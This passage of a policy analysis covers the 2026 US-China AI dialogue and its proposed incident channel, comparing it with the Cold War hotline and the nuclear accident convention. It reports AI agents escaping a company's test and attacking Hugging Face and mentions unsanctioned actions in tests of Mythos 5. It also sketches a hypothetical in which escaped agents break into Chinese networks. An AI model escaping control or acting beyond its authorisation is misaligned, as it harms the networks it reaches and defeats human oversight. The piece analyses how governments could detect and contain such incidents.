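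Bessent described the results to CNBC. He wanted the two governments to agree on which AI risks were major, and his examples included runaway agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. Three months earlier, he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, but he now listed loss of control among the subjects he wanted to discuss with China.

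However, he blamed OpenAI's management, not the agents, for the summer's attack on Hugging Face, and did not see it as a problem for diplomats. He said the companies could slow down whenever they liked. If he is right, the remedy is to hold American companies liable, and talks with China can add little. But agents that escape in one country can reach computers in another, and a foreign government that finds them on its networks may not wait for an American court to decide who was at fault.

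Company heads had a larger audience on 23 September, when they took part in a UN Security Council session on AI. The Council first discussed AI in July 2023, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi briefed it. Unlike the AI summits, the Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it used that power to require all states to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution on AI would move a country directly to step five of the scale of priority.

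A Security Council resolution to control AI is very unlikely at present. The United States and China can each veto one, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Council a year earlier that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. At the session, people who sell AI warned the Council, which deals with war and peace, about the technology's dangers, but a discussion there does not oblige anyone to act.

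### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. It followed weeks of public calls for stricter AI rules, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the final night. Xinhua published the Chinese list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording in the table is as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

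| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

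The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Yonhap, Trump had been promoting the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". But the Chinese list and Xinhua's shorter bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), both use "AI" throughout, so Chinese officials either never accepted the new name or saw no need to use it.

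The difference is probably harmless, since Trump uses his term for AI in general. But it could still cause trouble. No incident has ever involved superintelligence as researchers define it, so an official who wanted to keep quiet about an embarrassing escape could use that definition as an excuse. Two governments that rely on each other for warnings should at least agree on which incidents the warnings cover.

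The United States and China had publicly agreed on little beyond the dialogue and the incident channel. The American fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The passages about the dialogue and the channel do not mention loss of control, extinction or any particular misuse of AI. The Chinese list also leaves out advanced chips.

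AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The order may not mean much, since Xinhua sent out an urgent bulletin on the AI dialogue more than four hours before it published the full list. Below the eight items, the list mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

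### How an incident channel would work

If AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and started breaking into computers in China, a working channel would need roughly five steps.

1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough for a warning.
3. A duty officer sends Beijing a message that identifies the system, describes what it is doing and explains how to block it.
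4. Chinese officials confirm that the message is genuine. They alert the people who defend the affected networks, and tell their leaders that the United States is not attacking.
5. The two sides keep each other informed until somebody has stopped the agents.

The fourth step is the best reason to have a channel. Hundreds of agents running on American computers and breaking into Chinese ones could look to China exactly like an American cyberattack, and China might retaliate before anyone understood the mistake. Bessent had this kind of danger in mind when he spoke on 10 November of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

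A channel between governments is no help if the company has not discovered the incident, and Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its own. Even after discovering one, American companies have no general federal duty to report such escapes, and the reports that California requires go to state officials. China's incident guide is for products such as chatbots and may be no more help to a laboratory there.

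Officials would then need a threshold for sending alerts. Stan reported that at the September talks the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, since it did little economic damage and the target was another company. But if the threshold were much lower, and governments reported every unsanctioned action like those in the British institute's tests of Mythos 5, the recipients might stop reading the alerts.

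Some incidents would also be hard to classify. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The incident involved AI and both countries, but a message about it would have been an accusation. An official who receives an accusation through a line meant for warnings about accidents may be slower to trust the next message.

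EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government has explained who would staff the channel or what would have to happen after an alert. Staffing matters because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so one capital is usually asleep while the other is at work, and AI agents can do a great deal of damage overnight. The duties that follow an alert matter just as much. The country that sends a warning might have to shut the system down or only report it, and the country that receives the warning might or might not have to refrain from retaliating.

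Without a duty to warn, a government will often prefer to keep quiet. Warning a rival reveals what an American or Chinese laboratory has built, and perhaps which software flaws its agents have found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this disclosure does the sender 1 unit of harm and that a mistaken retaliation would do it 100. The warning is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of retaliation by more than one percentage point. Officials who expect to contain the agents within hours may think the chance is already below 1%, and they will sometimes be wrong. An agreed duty would help because frightened officials would no longer have to make that estimate during the incident.

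### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their capitals this way after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when urgent messages between the leaders had taken many hours to arrive. Their memorandum of June 1963 specified the cable route, the backup radio route and the equipment, and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader. Operators had the link running ten weeks later and sent test messages around the clock.

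The 1963 memorandum did not define a threshold either. The link was for use "in time of emergency", and the leaders could judge what counted as one. The AI channel could therefore work without a definition too. But in a nuclear crisis both leaders would normally know that something was wrong, while an AI incident might begin inside a company without either of them hearing about it. The people who ran the 1963 link also knew exactly who would be at the other end. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent was still describing the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

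The hotline helped leaders explain activity that might alarm the other side. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not assume that the United States was joining the war. A government whose AI agents were found on a rival's networks would need to send a similar message.

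In 1971 Washington and Moscow added a duty to warn, promising to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Governments reached a wider agreement after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Soviet officials did not announce until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. The convention adopted that September requires states to report nuclear accidents that could spread significant radiation across borders, and both the United States and China have joined it. It could be a better model for AI than the hotline, because it covers civilian accidents and obliges governments to report them.

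China and the United States have had their own hotlines for years, with mixed results. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority in Beijing. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have sometimes refused to talk to show displeasure. That makes sense in an argument about airspace, but it would be dangerous if AI agents were spreading through both countries' networks, so the AI channel needs a rule that somebody always answers.

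### What happened in November?

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be valuable because China is outside the network of institutes that already compares these methods.

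Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention the AI Dialogue or the incident channel. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which he called one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks at some length, and they do not mention an exchange of testing methods.

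Whether the promised November exchange took place therefore depends on what the two governments meant by it. Yonhap had suggested in September that it meant the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the exchange happened on time, because the presidents discussed AI there. If it meant a working session in which officials compared tests and settled how the channel would operate, neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks show that it took place. Such a session may have happened in private, but Bessent had announced the subjects in advance and listed the trip's achievements afterwards, so he had good reason to mention it if it succeeded.

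The military agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent described it as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". It is also less well documented. Both governments published the nuclear statement, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains no agreement on military AI, only Xi's general request for human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

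As Bessent described it, the agreement would require the Pentagon to change very little, because its directive on autonomous weapons already requires human judgement. A commander who sends out a weapon that picks its own targets has still launched the operation. The agreement also leaves "major" undefined, so each army can decide which of its operations count. It might make an accidental war slightly less likely. It would not cover agents that escape from a company's laboratory, because nobody would have ordered a military operation.

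### APEC, the G7 and the G20

Other leaders' meetings did even less about frontier AI. At the APEC summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination between the two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a warning line between two capitals is not a global rule. The two leaders differ more on whether the next step should be a world organisation for AI cooperation, which Xi promoted at the previous year's APEC summit in South Korea and the Trump administration does not want.

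In September, Kratsios wrote in a post that Stan quotes that the American government was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". That description might well cover a binding duty to report AI accidents, like the one governments accepted for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, if many countries joined it, though perhaps not if only two did.

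The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, has a longer record on the subject. In 2023 its members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which lists risks such as models copying themselves or training other models. The G7 leaders met at Évian in France in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not discuss it. China is not a member, so the G7 can't settle anything between China and the United States.

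The G20 includes both the United States and China. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan. G20 leaders will not meet until mid-December, in Miami. Hosts shaped the agendas of the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, and the United States is likely to keep loss of control off the formal programme in Miami, though Trump and Xi can raise it in private.

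### A subject for the Treasury

The choice of negotiators shows that the American government treated AI as an economic issue in 2026. Security officials and diplomats had handled the talks in 2024, but the Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for trade handled them in 2026. The published wording on AI gives no task to a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. Those agencies may well have briefed the negotiators, but an official who wanted to know whether Beijing took runaway AI seriously would still have had to ask the people negotiating about tariffs.

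This made practical sense. Bessent and He had already negotiated several trade truces and could reach their presidents quickly. Bessent also knew something about dangerous models, because he had spent the spring worrying about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the banks. A mid-level security official would have had more time for the details but much less influence.

The drawback of this arrangement is that AI safety becomes one item in a larger bargain. At the September meeting Bessent and He also discussed a tariff truce that was due to expire on 10 November. If the trade talks fail, they may stop meeting, and the AI channel could lapse just when relations are bad enough to make misunderstandings likely. In 2022 China suspended several military and climate talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. A channel run by duty officers in both capitals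 would be easier to protect from such disputes than one that depends on two politicians.

Chips are the most valuable thing either government could have offered, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, but the AI items in the September texts do not cover them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

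Bessent sees no contradiction in this. He told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with an agreement to keep humans involved, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His position is coherent, since Washington and Moscow kept building missiles while their hotline was running. But the two governments have agreed only on things that leave their AI programmes unchanged, so each can keep racing and call the other if something goes badly wrong.

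WOKV (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Lei Jun, who runs the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, were guests at the May banquet in Beijing. Business leaders also attended the state dinner in Washington in September. Their attendance is weak evidence of influence, since presidents have long taken executives along on visits like these. The companies' presence at the Security Council is stronger evidence, because governments wanted to hear from them about the risk itself.

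Trump was willing to talk about AI risk with Xi but not to restrain American developers. He agreed to the channel at the Washington summit but said there that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

### How much is the agreement worth?

The Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could stop disputes from getting worse. The history of the US-Soviet hotline gives some support to that view. The 1963 memorandum required little more than keeping a line open, but within eight years the two governments had added a duty to warn each other. People who have already exchanged test messages and know one another's names can also react faster in an emergency.

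The two sides have also moved closer on what they are willing to discuss. According to participants, Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic question in 2024. By November 2026, Xi was asking Trump to help keep AI under human control, and Trump's Treasury Secretary had named runaway agents as a shared risk. Xi had been calling for human control since 2023, so the American position has changed more. That change is notable because the Trump administration objects to almost every other kind of international AI policy.

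Sceptics can point to events around the meetings. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly while large disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test the improved relations. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily complained that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may suspect that American requests to slow down or share test results are another way of holding China back.

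The sceptics' best evidence is the earlier talks, which also began with a personal agreement between two presidents but lapsed after one session. The new dialogue has survived longer, but by the end of November its published results were a name the two sides disagree on, a channel with no known staff, and a military understanding that only one side has described. These results are at step one of the scale of priority. The dialogue could reach step three if each government gives a named office the job of running the channel.

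Keeping that promise would require little of either government. They could name the offices, agree on two or three examples of incidents that require a warning, and send a daily test message without giving up any chips or delaying a model. If they have not done this by the middle of 2027, the burden will not be a convincing excuse. Trump and Xi could announce the first of these details when they meet in Miami, but they will also need time for the tariff truce and proposed duty cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each country.
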